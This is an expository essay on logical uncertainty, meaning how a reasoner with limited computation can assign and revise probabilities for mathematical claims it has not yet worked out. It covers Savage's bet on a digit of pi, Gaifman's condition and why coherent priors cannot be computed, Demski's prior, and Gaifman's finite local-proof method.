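# Assigning and revising probabilities for claims an agent can state but has not computed

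## What it means to state a claim without being able to evaluate it

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that logic or a known computation already fixes, but that the reasoner has not worked out. A mathematician can be uncertain in this way about whether a 100-digit number is prime, a chess player about whether a move is safe, and an engineer about the output of a simulation that is still running. Probability theory has well-tested rules for uncertainty about the outside world, which people reduce by observing, but it offers much less guidance when only calculation is missing. Since the 1960s, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to extend it to such cases. The problem also matters for designing artificial reasoners, because any physical machine has limited computing power and has to act on claims whose consequences it has not yet derived.

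The usual example is a distant digit of pi. StorageReview set the record for computing pi in November 2025, with 314 trillion digits, according to Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits*. The googolth digit, at position 10^100, is far beyond that. Most people would say the probability that it is odd is 1/2, since nothing they know favours odd over even. Yet the definition of pi settles the answer, so their uncertainty doesn't come from a missing observation.

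A coin toss differs from the digit less sharply than it first appears to. Before the coin lands, heads and tails are both consistent with everything the onlooker knows, and the onlooker only has to look to find out which occurred. But LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry in the forum's wiki, points out that the air currents and muscle movements behind a toss also leave only one possible outcome. The forum post *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* goes further and objects that reasoning about the digit is no more confusing than reasoning about an empirical matter. This is fair as a remark about everyday judgement, since people give a probability of 1/2 in both cases and for much the same reason. The difficulty arises when someone tries to write down the rules that such judgements should obey.

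### Prior, likelihood and logical omniscience

A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before taking some piece of evidence into account. A likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence. Bayes's rule combines the two into a new probability for the hypothesis h, given the evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(e) is the average of the likelihoods over all the hypotheses on the reasoner's list, weighted by their priors. Suppose a coin is either fair or double-headed, with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and it lands heads three times. The likelihood of this evidence is 1/8 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is double-headed. The probability that the coin is double-headed rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/8), or about 0.47.

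Bayes' rule takes the likelihoods as given, but as the LessWrong entry notes, evaluating P(e | h) requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. Anybody can work this out for a coin, but a theory may need a month of computing before it yields a prediction. Until then, someone can state h and observe e without knowing P(e | h).

The standard theory assumes that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes, an idealisation philosophers call logical omniscience. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the probability axioms and give 1 to every sentence that is provable from what the reasoner accepts and 0 to every refutable one. The axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi either prove or refute the claim that the googolth digit of pi is odd. A coherent reasoner must therefore give the claim 1 or 0, and the natural answer of 1/2 is incoherent. The same holds for any claim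 that a finite computation could settle.

Bayes's rule describes in detail how a reasoner learns from observation, but it cannot account for learning from arithmetic. If e is the result of a calculation, a coherent reasoner already gives e probability 1. Then P(h | e) = P(h) for every h, so finishing the calculation changes none of the reasoner's probabilities.

### Savage's bet on a digit of pi

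The American statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the theory of probability as personal degree of belief, described a problem with his own theory in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He considered a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. The theory's postulates require people to act on the logical implications of all they know, so the person must compute the digit, even if doing so would cost more than the prize.

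Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10. Someone who gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 values a guess at $1 and a sure answer at $10, so they will pay up to $9 for the computation and guess if it costs more. This is sensible, but it depends on probabilities that coherence forbids. A coherent bettor must give the right digit probability 1 from the beginning, so the theory assigns no value to the computation that would find it.

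Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking, or whether the attempt would lead to paradox. The philosopher Hacking saw that the puzzle is not specific to pi and arises wherever one claim follows from others. He proposed a standard of consistency tied to what the person actually knows. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) restate the challenge as how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn something just by thinking or computing. They suggest keeping the incoherent probabilities and measuring how incoherent they are.

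Assigning a probability of 1/2 to an uncomputed claim while keeping the rest of the standard theory causes trouble, because a false mathematical statement implies everything. The LessWrong entry shows this with a bet, where P is the actual parity of the googolth digit and Q is the other parity. The bettor gives Q a probability of 1/2. Because Q is false, it implies that the bettor will win $1 billion, so the bet seems to be worth at least $500 million. But Q also implies that the bettor will lose $1 billion. The mistake is to treat all the consequences of an unrefuted falsehood as already known, and any replacement for the standard theory has to say which consequences count at a given moment.

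Several philosophers have answered by admitting "impossible worlds", situations in which a mathematical falsehood holds, and spreading probability over them. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, finds this unhelpful and gives a chess example. A weak player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knew that the opposing bishop could reach its square, knew the two possible replies, and knew how each of them loses. Schwarz asks what impossible situation the player had in mind, and no candidate, such as one in which the bishop could not move, is plausible. The player had all the information but had not put it together, so the failure was one of access. The example is evidence against impossible worlds as a description of the player's thinking, but the player still needs a probability to decide how far to trust the move before the clock runs out. Schwarz doubts that a simple general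 model of access exists.

### Uncomputed, uncomputable and unstated hypotheses

The agent cannot determine the digit of pi or the chess move because it lacks the time. It may also be unable to evaluate a hypothesis for other reasons, and more computing power helps with some of these more than others.

A hypothesis is *uncomputed* if the reasoner has stated it but has not yet derived the consequences that matter, although some program would. Examples are "The googolth digit of pi is odd" and a detailed model of a storm that no one has run yet.

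A hypothesis is *uncomputable* if the reasoner can state it but no program could derive all its predictions. For example, a box might show one light per second, and the hypothesis might be that the nth light is green exactly when the nth computer program eventually stops running. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops. If such a program existed, one could use it to build another that gets the prediction for its own code and does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong. A reasoner can still test the hypothesis on some lights, for instance by running the fifth program, seeing it stop and checking that the fifth light is green, but it cannot predict all of them.

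A hypothesis is *unstated* if it is not on the reasoner's list, perhaps because nobody has thought of it or because it is too big to write down. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the problem of size with two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold every possible game in his head, so his list contains the true one. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, so every hypothesis she can hold in full detail may be false. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she will have to revise her beliefs in ways that do not fit the standard Bayesian framework.

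Suppose the coin lands heads 80% of the time, but the reasoner's list of hypotheses still contains only "fair" and "double-headed". The first tail rules out "double-headed", so "fair" gets probability 1 and keeps it, even if 800 of the next thousand tosses land heads. Bayes's rule only moves probability among the hypotheses on the list, so their probabilities sum to 1 even if all of them are false.

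A hypothesis can go from unstated to stated, and from stated to computed. Once somebody writes down "this coin lands heads 80% of the time", its likelihoods take only a moment to compute. The likelihoods of a new physical theory are usually uncomputed when it is first stated, and may remain so for years.

### Proof, truth and computation

Discussions of logical uncertainty usually take their sentences from Peano arithmetic, the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. The axioms include the rules that zero follows no other number, that adding zero changes nothing, and that a property holds for all numbers if it holds for zero and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n. The language of Peano arithmetic can express claims about primes, the digits of pi and the behaviour of any computer program.

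A sentence is provable if a finite chain of steps leads to it from the axioms. A program can check such a chain line by line, and by going through all possible chains in order, it will eventually find a proof of any provable sentence. A sentence is true if it holds for the actual numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call the standard model. If the axioms are true, everything they prove is true. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no list of axioms that a program can generate proves all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods.

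Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a finite check of that number proves the conjecture false. If it is true, checking even numbers one by one never ends, and Peano arithmetic may or may not contain a proof. The googolth digit of pi is a simpler case because the axioms prove or refute any claim about its value. Coherence therefore fixes the probability of each possible digit, but leaves some freedom over sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. A reasoner cannot in general tell which sentences those are, because no program correctly sorts all sentences into provable and unprovable.

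Probabilities themselves may or may not be computable. A probability is computable if a program can return a number within any requested distance of the correct value. It is limit computable if a program can print a series of guesses that approaches the correct value, even if it never indicates how close they are. For example, a program can guess whether another program halts by starting with "it never stops", running the other program, and switching to "it stops" if it does. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it remains "it never stops", nobody can tell whether it is final.

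Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, compare quantities that are merely limit computable with those that a program approaches from below. When a program approaches a probability from below, the reasoner at least knows that the probability is no smaller than the latest guess. A merely limit computable quantity may be above or below the latest guess by any margin, and they conclude that for finite beings it is as useless as a quantity that arithmetic cannot define at all. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they trust them on finite data only where they know something about the speed of convergence. The argument is convincing against a method that is only guaranteed to converge eventually. It has less force against a method that also has guarantees about the guesses along the way. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical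 Induction*, claim such guarantees for an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all sentences and refines them over time.

### What a usable method must do

Savage's bettor has to choose before the computation is finished, so a usable method must return a probability in the time available, however far the calculation has got. This rules out any method that first works out all the consequences of the bettor's beliefs.

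A method for assigning probabilities must give better answers when it has more time, and it should do so before it reaches a full proof. Speed alone is not enough, since a method that answers 1/2 to every yes-or-no question is very fast. About one in 230 numbers with 100 digits is prime, so 1/230 is a reasonable starting probability that an arbitrary 100-digit number is prime. Suppose a quick check shows that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. About one in 61 of the 100-digit numbers that pass this test is prime, so the probability rises to about 1/61. The change comes from calculation alone, because the reasoner has observed nothing new about the world and whether the number is prime was already fixed.

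The method must also be able to change its starting assumptions (the prior, the list of hypotheses and any axioms the reasoner holds with certainty). Bayes's rule alone cannot do this. A hypothesis with a prior of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence, because the rule multiplies by the prior, and one with a prior of 1 stays at 1. The reasoner that left the 80% coin off its list needs another procedure to notice that the list is inadequate and add to it, and this procedure must work within the same time limits as everything else.

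## Gaifman's probabilities over all sentences, and why they cannot be computed

Someone designing a reasoner first has to decide how consistent its probabilities must be. The strictest requirement is full coherence over every sentence of a rich language. A coherent reasoner is logically omniscient, so this requirement cannot help Savage's bettor, who has to choose before the computation ends. Coherence is still the natural place to start, because several weaker methods try to approximate a coherent assignment, and because the reasons no program can compute one show which requirements must be dropped.

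The philosopher Rudolf Carnap began the formal study of probabilities on sentences, but he used only a fragment of a language. *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) describes this fragment as having a list of names, a few predicates such as "is red", and no words for "all" or "some". From 1956 on, Hilary Putnam demanded that an inductive logic have a language rich enough to express the hypotheses of empirical science, and that its probabilities be accessible, so that the logic could serve as the design for a machine that learns from data. Mercier and colleagues start from these two demands. They read the first as requiring at least the language of arithmetic, and they treat computability as the gold standard of access.

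In *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, the logician Haim Gaifman (1964) assigned probabilities to the sentences of full first-order languages, which add "for every object" and "there is an object" to Carnap's vocabulary.

### Probabilities as weights on models

A model is a collection of objects together with a decision about which predicates hold of which objects. It therefore makes every sentence of the language either true or false. A coherent probability P gives each sentence a number that is at least 0 and obeys two rules:

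- P(A) = 1 if A is true in every model.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if no model makes both A and B true.

Distributing a total weight of 1 over the models always yields such a P, where P(A) is the total weight of the models in which A is true. If a language has only the claims "it is raining" and "it is cold", there are four models. With weights of 0.4 for rain and cold, 0.1 for rain without cold, 0.2 for cold without rain and 0.3 for neither, the probability of rain is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Conversely, every coherent assignment to sentences comes from some such distribution, which is the central theorem of the subject.

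A rich language has infinitely many models, but the two rules only concern finite combinations of sentences. Mercier and colleagues show that if no model satisfies every sentence in an infinite sequence of stronger and stronger sentences, the probability reaches 0 at a finite stage. This is because any contradiction has a finite proof, so finitely many of the sentences already contradict each other. A standard theorem of measure theory then extends the probabilities from single sentences to infinite combinations of them.

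For arithmetic, the relevant models are those that satisfy the Peano axioms. These include the standard model, which contains only the ordinary numbers, and nonstandard models, which also contain objects larger than any ordinary number. Yuan (2016) explains in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that a coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms is in effect uncertain about which of these models is the real one. Such a reasoner can still learn some mathematics. If it accepts that the Peano axioms are consistent, it drops the models in which that claim is false and rescales the weights of the rest. But the googolth digit of pi is the same in every model, so the reasoner is already certain of it.

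### The Gaifman condition

If all numbers have some property F, then the first n numbers have it, so the probability of "all numbers have F" can never exceed the probability that the first n do. As n grows, the second probability falls or stays level and approaches a limit. The Gaifman condition requires the two to meet:

P(for every x, F(x)) = lim (n → ∞) P(F(0) and F(1) and ... and F(n))

By the same condition, the probability of "some number has F" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has F.

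The two rules of coherence do not imply this condition. A reasoner can give positive probability to nonstandard models in which every ordinary number has F but one of the additional objects lacks it, and then the limit is larger than the probability of the general claim. Gaifman and Snir exclude such models by requiring every model to have exactly the ordinary numbers as its objects. Mercier and colleagues prove that this requirement and the two rules together imply the condition. They also defend it as natural, since claiming that all swans are white is just claiming that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on.

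The condition matters because it allows a reasoner to learn general laws from instances. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(all have F | the first n have F) = P(all have F) / P(the first n have F)

Suppose a reasoner gives probability 0.1 to the hypothesis that a box will only ever show green lights. After n green lights, the hypothesis has probability 0.1 divided by the prior probability that the first n lights are green. If that prior probability falls towards 0.1 as n grows, the ratio approaches 1, and a long run of green lights makes the reasoner nearly certain of the hypothesis. If it falls only to 0.4, the ratio never exceeds 0.25, however many green lights appear. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) extends Gaifman's theory to a richer logic and proves that instances drive a general claim to probability 1 if and only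 if the claim starts above 0 and the prior probability that the first n instances all hold falls towards the claim's starting probability as n grows.

Gaifman and Snir call it dogmatic to give a consistent sentence probability 0. They show that if the evidence eventually distinguishes any two models, the probability of each hypothesis tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. Two reasoners who rule out the same things in advance also come to agree. Both results hold with probability 1 according to the reasoner's own prior, so Gaifman and Snir call them an inner justification, which does not show that the prior was a good one. They give no estimate of how long agreement takes.

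### What the condition does to Goldbach's conjecture

A finite check settles each case of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For 8, Peano arithmetic proves that 3 and 5 are prime and that 3 + 5 = 8.

If the conjecture is true, Peano arithmetic proves every one of these instances. A coherent reasoner gives each provable sentence probability 1, including, for every n, the claim that the first n cases hold. The Gaifman condition requires the conjecture's probability to equal the limit of these probabilities, which is 1. If the conjecture is false, a counterexample refutes it, so the reasoner gives the conjecture probability 0. The reasoner therefore has the right answer to a problem from 1742 before seeing any evidence, even if no proof from the axioms exists.

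The same argument works for more complicated sentences. The twin prime conjecture claims that for every n there are two primes above n that differ by 2. If such a pair exists above a given n, Peano arithmetic can prove it by exhibiting the pair. If none exists, it refutes every candidate in turn, and the condition gives the claim that there is one probability 0. Each instance of the conjecture thus has probability 1 or 0 according to whether it is true, and a further use of the condition gives the conjecture its own correct value. Mercier and colleagues repeat this step for any number of alternations between "for every" and "there is". They conclude that over Peano arithmetic only one probability function satisfies the Gaifman condition, and it gives 1 to all true sentences and 0 to all false ones. (Their statement of the theorem multiplies the probabilities of incompatible sentences where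 it should add them, but the proof relies on addition.)

A probability function that tracks truth this perfectly can't even be defined in arithmetic, let alone computed. A quantity is arithmetically definable if some formula in the language of arithmetic picks out its approximations to any accuracy. All computable and limit computable quantities are definable, and so is anything a program could compute with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. Alfred Tarski proved that truth in arithmetic isn't definable. If a formula picked out the true sentences, one could use it to write a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not. A definable probability satisfying the condition would supply such a formula, namely "the sentence has probability 1", so no probability satisfying the condition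 is definable.

### Restricting the demand to observations

Gaifman and Snir knew about this obstacle and worked around it. They were interested in empirical uncertainty and treated mathematics as known. They showed that the probabilities of simple observational sentences, such as "toss 13 lands heads and toss 14 does not", determine the probabilities of all other sentences. They counted a prior as definable if it is definable on those simple sentences. For independent tosses of a coin with chance p of heads, the probability of a particular result with k heads and m tails is p^k × (1 − p)^m. A program can compute this whenever it can compute p.

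Mercier and colleagues object that the simple sentences contain no arithmetic apart from the names of numbers, so restricting the prior to them gives up the rich language that Putnam wanted. The prior would still be definable if it included sentences up to some fixed level of complexity, but it would be computable only for sentences with bounded quantifiers, such as "every number below 1,000 has F". Gaifman and Snir's restriction is reasonable for a statistician who treats mathematics as settled. The objection is decisive for logical uncertainty, however, because the arithmetical sentences are the ones in doubt, and Gaifman and Snir's function assigns each of them a probability of 1 or 0.

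Gaifman and Snir prove that even a prior over observations can avoid dogmatism about a wider class of hypotheses only if its definition becomes more complex. For example, given any computable prior over coin tosses, a program can generate a sequence that the prior predicts badly. Before each toss, the program estimates the prior's probability for heads, given the tosses so far, and picks a result that has probability below 2/3. The prior therefore gives the first 20 results a probability below (2/3)^20, or about 0.0003, and by the Gaifman condition it gives the whole sequence probability 0. It does so even though "the tosses follow this program" is a consistent hypothesis that the language can express. A more complex prior can give this hypothesis a positive probability, but it will give probability 0 to some more complex sequence.

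### Replacing truth with provability

The other option is to drop the Gaifman condition. Mercier and colleagues require only coherence as defined earlier, meaning that every sentence provable in Peano arithmetic gets probability 1, and that probabilities add for sentences that Peano arithmetic proves incompatible. Goldbach's conjecture then gets 1 if it is provable and 0 if it is false, but if it is true and unprovable, its probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

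Limit computable priors of this kind exist. One construction starts with a list of the theorems of Peano arithmetic and goes through all sentences in a fixed order. It adds each sentence to the list unless those already on it refute the sentence; otherwise it adds the negation. As with guessing whether a program halts, the procedure treats each sentence as unrefuted until a search finds a refutation, and the guess about each sentence changes only finitely often. The finished list is consistent and contains every sentence or its negation, so assigning probability 1 to the sentences on it and 0 to the rest is coherent.

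Conditioning cannot change a prior that assigns only 1s and 0s, so Mercier and colleagues mix several lists that start from different assumptions. One list might begin with "the first light is green" and have weight 0.3, and another with "the first light is not green" and have weight 0.7. If the first light is green, all the weight moves to the first list, and the probabilities of other sentences may change too. Conditional probabilities remain limit computable because they are ratios of limit computable numbers.

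### Why no program can compute a coherent prior

Limit computability is the best that can be achieved. Suppose a program could return P(A) to within 1/4 for every sentence A, where P is coherent over Peano arithmetic. If A is provable, P(A) is 1 and the program returns at least 3/4. If A is refutable, P(A) is 0 and the program returns at most 1/4. The program can be extended into a sorter that prints "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. The sorter always stops. It prints "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one, and it may print either for the rest.

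No such sorter can exist if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's method for writing arithmetical sentences that refer to themselves gives a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "the sorter prints 'no' when given S". If the sorter prints "no", Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, because the run is a finite computation. Peano arithmetic then proves S, so the sorter should have printed "yes". If the sorter prints "yes", Peano arithmetic can prove that too, which refutes S, so the sorter should have printed "no".

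Every program that assigns probabilities to all arithmetical sentences is wrong by more than 1/4 on infinitely many sentences that the axioms prove or refute. If there were only finitely many such errors, a programmer could list the correct answers for those sentences and obtain a working sorter, which is impossible.

No program can approach every probability from below, with its latest guess always a lower bound. Mercier and colleagues prove this by extracting a complete consistent list of sentences from the prior, but the sorter gives a shorter proof. Such a program would also approach P(not A) from below. Since P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1, subtracting a lower bound on P(not A) from 1 gives an upper bound on P(A). The program could wait until the two bounds on P(A) were within 1/4 of each other, which would make it the program already shown to be impossible.

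### Demski's prior

The mixtures of Mercier and colleagues show that limit computable priors exist, but they provide no basis for preferring one set of starting assumptions to another. Demski's earlier *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) proposes a more principled way to set the weights. Its prior is similar in aim to the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs, but it generates logical theories rather than programs.

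A random process writes sentences one symbol at a time, so shorter sentences tend to come up more often. The procedure keeps each sentence that is consistent with those already kept and discards the rest. It continues forever, and the prior probability of a sentence A is the chance that A is eventually kept. For arithmetic, the procedure can start with the Peano axioms already among the kept sentences.

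This prior is coherent. A provable sentence never contradicts the list, so over endless draws it is eventually added with probability 1, while a refutable sentence never is. If the list contains "A or B", it cannot also contain the negations of both, so at least one of A and B will eventually appear. If A and B are incompatible, exactly one appears, so the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. The prior is also non-dogmatic, since any consistent sentence has some chance of being drawn first.

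The procedure depends on which sentences are consistent, and no program can determine this in general. Demski gives an algorithm that approaches the prior in the limit. To estimate the probability of A, it adds random sentences to a list until the list contains A or its negation. After each addition, it searches for a contradiction for a limited time t and removes the new sentence if it finds one. It then records which of the two sentences came up, raises t and starts a new list. As t grows, undetected contradictions become rare, and the proportion of lists that end with A approaches the prior probability of A. If someone stops the algorithm early, it treats a theorem whose proof is too long to find like any other unproved sentence. This is sensible for a limited reasoner, but Demski does not claim a bound on the error at any stage.

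The prior also has shortcomings that more computing power would not fix. Demski acknowledges that even infinitely many confirming instances do not bring a general claim to probability 1. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable. Its negation is then consistent with the axioms and may be the first sentence drawn, so the negation has positive probability. Every instance of the conjecture is provable and already has probability 1, so conditioning on the instances changes nothing.

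Another problem is that a coherent prior can ignore statistical evidence, so coherence is evidently not enough to make a prior reasonable. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop*, a forum post about work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a property Q that holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100. For an arbitrary number n in that range, a reasoner who knows only this statistic should give "n has Q" a probability of about 0.9. Demski's prior gives about 0.5, because both "n has Q" and "n lacks Q" are consistent with the statistic and the random process is about as likely to write one as the other. In workshop notes on such priors, Hahn asks that they respect such statistics and reports that neither Demski's prior nor Hutter's does.

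### The wish-list of Hutter and colleagues

Hutter and colleagues wanted a prior over sentences that agrees with any probabilities the user has already fixed, supports consistent inference, and reduces to ordinary deduction when all probabilities are 0 or 1. It should also allow Bayesian learning from evidence, converge to the truth in the limit, and let instances confirm general claims. They proved that priors with all these properties exist.

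Learning general claims requires the Gaifman condition, as the ratio for the green lights showed, and also that no serious possibility starts with probability 0. Hutter and colleagues name the second requirement after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event of probability 0 is physically impossible. Its strong form requires positive probability for every sentence that is true in some model. This conflicts with the Gaifman condition on the sentence "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the Peano axioms", if those axioms are consistent. Gödel's work then implies that the axioms cannot refute the sentence, so it is true in some nonstandard model and the strong form requires a positive probability. But for each ordinary number, a finite check shows that it encodes no such proof, so the Gaifman condition requires probability 0.

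Hutter and colleagues keep the Gaifman condition but weaken the other requirement, so that only sentences that hold in some well-behaved model need a positive probability. For arithmetic, a well-behaved model has no objects beyond the ordinary numbers. One can build a prior that meets both requirements by listing all the sentences that have a well-behaved model, choosing one such model for each, and giving the nth model a weight of 1/2^n. No program can carry out this construction, because none can determine which sentences belong on the list.

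A program cannot approach such a distribution in the limit either. Garrabrant and colleagues call the distribution of Hutter and colleagues quite desirable but note that it has no computable approximation, a result they credit to Will Sawin and Abram Demski. MIRI's *New report* (2014) presents the theorem, which Sawin and Demski wrote up after a workshop in July 2013. It applies to programs whose probabilities converge to a coherent limit. If such a program's probability for every true claim of the form "all numbers pass this check" converges to 1, the program must eventually give a very low probability to some true claim of the form "for every n there is an m that passes this check".

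To see why, let S be a self-referring sentence equivalent to "at infinitely many stages, the program gives S a probability below 0.01", which has the form "for every stage there is a later stage at which ...". Suppose S is false. Then after some stage N the program always gives S a probability of at least 0.01. A program can check this fact about all later stages one stage at a time, so by assumption the program comes to give it probability 1. But the fact implies that S is false, so the probability of S must go to 0, which contradicts its staying at or above 0.01. S is therefore true. Its probability is below 0.01 at infinitely many stages, so the limit can be at most 0.01. The same argument works with any positive number in place of 0.01.

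The prior of Hutter and colleagues would have to give S probability 1, so no such program can approach it. The theorem also applies to programs that aim only to learn claims such as Goldbach's conjecture and give up the rest of the Gaifman condition. Sawin and Demski show that any program that succeeds at this becomes confident that some slightly more complicated true claims are false.

### What the ideals are good for

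A program can approach Demski's prior, so a reasoner can aim for it, but no program can approach a prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) turns two features of a coherent prior like Demski's into standards for a reasoner with limited computing power. The beliefs the reasoner approaches over time should be logically consistent, and they should give positive probability to every consistent theory that a program can list. The paper credits the first formal statement of the second standard to Demski. Both standards apply only to the beliefs the reasoner approaches, so it can meet them without being coherent at any particular moment, and they don't limit its mistakes at that moment. The paper adds other standards, such as calibration, which requires that about 90% of the claims given probability 0.9 be true.

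A designer can use the convergence theorems of Gaifman and Snir to tell which disagreements more data will settle and which ones they have to settle themselves when choosing the prior.

A prior that a program can compute outright cannot respect every logical relation between sentences. Mercier and colleagues remark that a probability function that ignored all of these relations would be easy to compute but would leave little reason to use a logical language. They suggest looking for a compromise, in which a reasoner that has learned A, and that A implies B, should be certain of B but need not know in advance every implication that Peano arithmetic proves. They leave open whether a satisfactory theory can be built on this rule. Gaifman had proposed a similar compromise in 2004, requiring coherence only for what the agent can deduce within a finite set of sentences.

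## Gaifman's finite method: probabilities within what the agent can deduce

A bettor who cannot compute a distant digit of pi can still see that it is either odd or even, but not both. It is reasonable to require that the bettor's probabilities for odd and even add up to 1, but not that one of them already be 0. A designer who gives up full coherence therefore has to say which logical relations a reasoner must respect. A natural answer is the relations it can deduce, but this is hard to state precisely.

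### Hacking's limit and Gaifman's objection

The best-known defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument. If a person's probabilities break the axioms, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together guarantee a loss. Ian Hacking examined this argument in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). Someone who gives probability 1/2 to a provable claim is sure to lose to a bookmaker who has the proof, but without the proof the bettor cannot see that the loss is certain. Hacking argued that a sure loss shows a fault only if the bettor could recognise it, so the Dutch book argument supports a weaker standard than full coherence. He proposed holding people responsible only for implications that a limited amount of deduction would reveal.

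Suppose a designer turns this into a rule that P(A) must not exceed P(B) if a proof of at most ten steps leads from A to B. Haim Gaifman objected in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) that implication within a fixed number of steps is not transitive. A may lead to B in ten steps and B to C in ten more, while the shortest proof from A to C takes twenty.

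The order of numbers, by contrast, is transitive. If P(A) is at most P(B) and P(B) is at most P(C), then P(A) is at most P(C), so the rule also covers the twenty-step implication. A thousand-step proof is a chain of short ones, so the rule covers it too. The ten-step rule therefore brings back the logical omniscience it was supposed to remove. Even a one-step limit would do so, because a reasoner that gives probability 1 to the axioms and to everything one step from what it already accepts gives probability 1 to every theorem.

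The length of a proof is also a poor measure of how hard it is to find. In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 as prime. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that it is not, by giving two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The proof is short, since anyone can check the multiplication on one sheet of paper, but it took more than 250 years for someone to find the factors. If an agent had to be consistent with every proof up to a length that included this one, Mersenne would count as inconsistent for not having found them.

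### Proofs inside a finite stock of sentences

Gaifman's solution is to limit which sentences may appear in a proof instead of how many steps it may have. The agent has a finite stock of sentences, and a proof counts only if every line belongs to the stock. Such a proof is a *local proof*.

Local implication is transitive. If one local proof leads from A to B and another from B to C, writing the second below the first gives a proof from A to C whose lines are all still in the stock. Chaining short proofs therefore never takes the agent outside its limits. The factors of 2^67 − 1 are no longer a difficulty either, because the sentence stating their product was not in Mersenne's stock.

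A program can find every sentence that has a local proof, though no comparable method exists for ordinary provability. The program marks the axioms in the stock, then marks any sentence in the stock that follows from marked sentences by one rule of inference, and repeats this until a round adds nothing. With 1,000 sentences in the stock, this takes at most 1,000 rounds. To find out what A implies, the program starts by marking A as well as the axioms.

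With proofs confined to the stock, the probability axioms become four requirements on the sentences in it:

- P(A) is never below 0.
- P(A) = 1 if A has a local proof.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if a local proof shows that A and B cannot both be true.
- P(A) = P(B) if local proofs lead from A to B and from B to A.

In the unrestricted theory, the last requirement follows from the others. If A and B are equivalent, then A and "not B" exclude each other and one of them must be true, so P(A) + P(not B) = 1. Since P(B) + P(not B) = 1, P(A) = P(B). But this derivation uses the sentence "A or not B", which may be missing from a finite stock, so the local theory must include the requirement separately.

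The *local algebra* is the structure formed by treating sentences as the same when local proofs show them to be equivalent. This grouping works only because local implication is transitive. Under a ten-step limit on proofs, A could be grouped with B, and B with C, but not A with C. Two equivalent sentences may occupy different places in the local algebra and have different probabilities if the stock contains no proof that connects them.

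These requirements can be met whenever the axioms are consistent, because any fully coherent assignment meets them. They also allow many assignments that full coherence forbids. For example, if the stock contains no computation of the googolth digit of pi, the agent may give "the digit is odd" a probability of 1/2.

### How much logic the agent gets for free

A designer still has to decide how to treat sentences combined with "and", "or" and "not". One option is to let the agent reason perfectly with these words and restrict only its knowledge of what the basic sentences mean. The philosopher Daniel Garber's 1983 system takes a similar approach. The other option is to treat each combination as a separate sentence, which the agent can use only if it is in the stock.

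Under the first option, the agent can represent its probabilities as weights on the rows of a table. Take the sentences "97 is prime" and "7 divides 97", and suppose the stock contains a proof that they can't both be true but doesn't contain the division of 97 by 7. Three combinations of truth values remain. The agent can base its starting weights on the 60 numbers from 61 to 120, of which 13 are prime, 9 are multiples of 7, and 38 are neither.

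| 97 is prime | 7 divides 97 | Weight before dividing | Weight after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| no | yes | 0.15 | 0 |
| no | no | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The agent then divides 97 by 7 and gets a remainder of 6. It deletes the second row and rescales the other two, so the probability that 97 is prime rises from 0.22 to 0.25. If it also finds that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 97, the probability reaches 1, because any composite number below 121 has a prime factor of 7 or less.

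The second row describes a mathematical impossibility, so it resembles the "impossible worlds" that Schwarz criticised. But the row means only that the stock does not rule out the combination, so nobody has to imagine a situation in which 7 divides 97. The table also avoids the problem with the bet on the wrong parity of a digit, where a false statement seemed to imply both winning and losing $1 billion. In a local algebra, a falsehood implies only what the agent can derive from it within the stock, so it need not imply either result.

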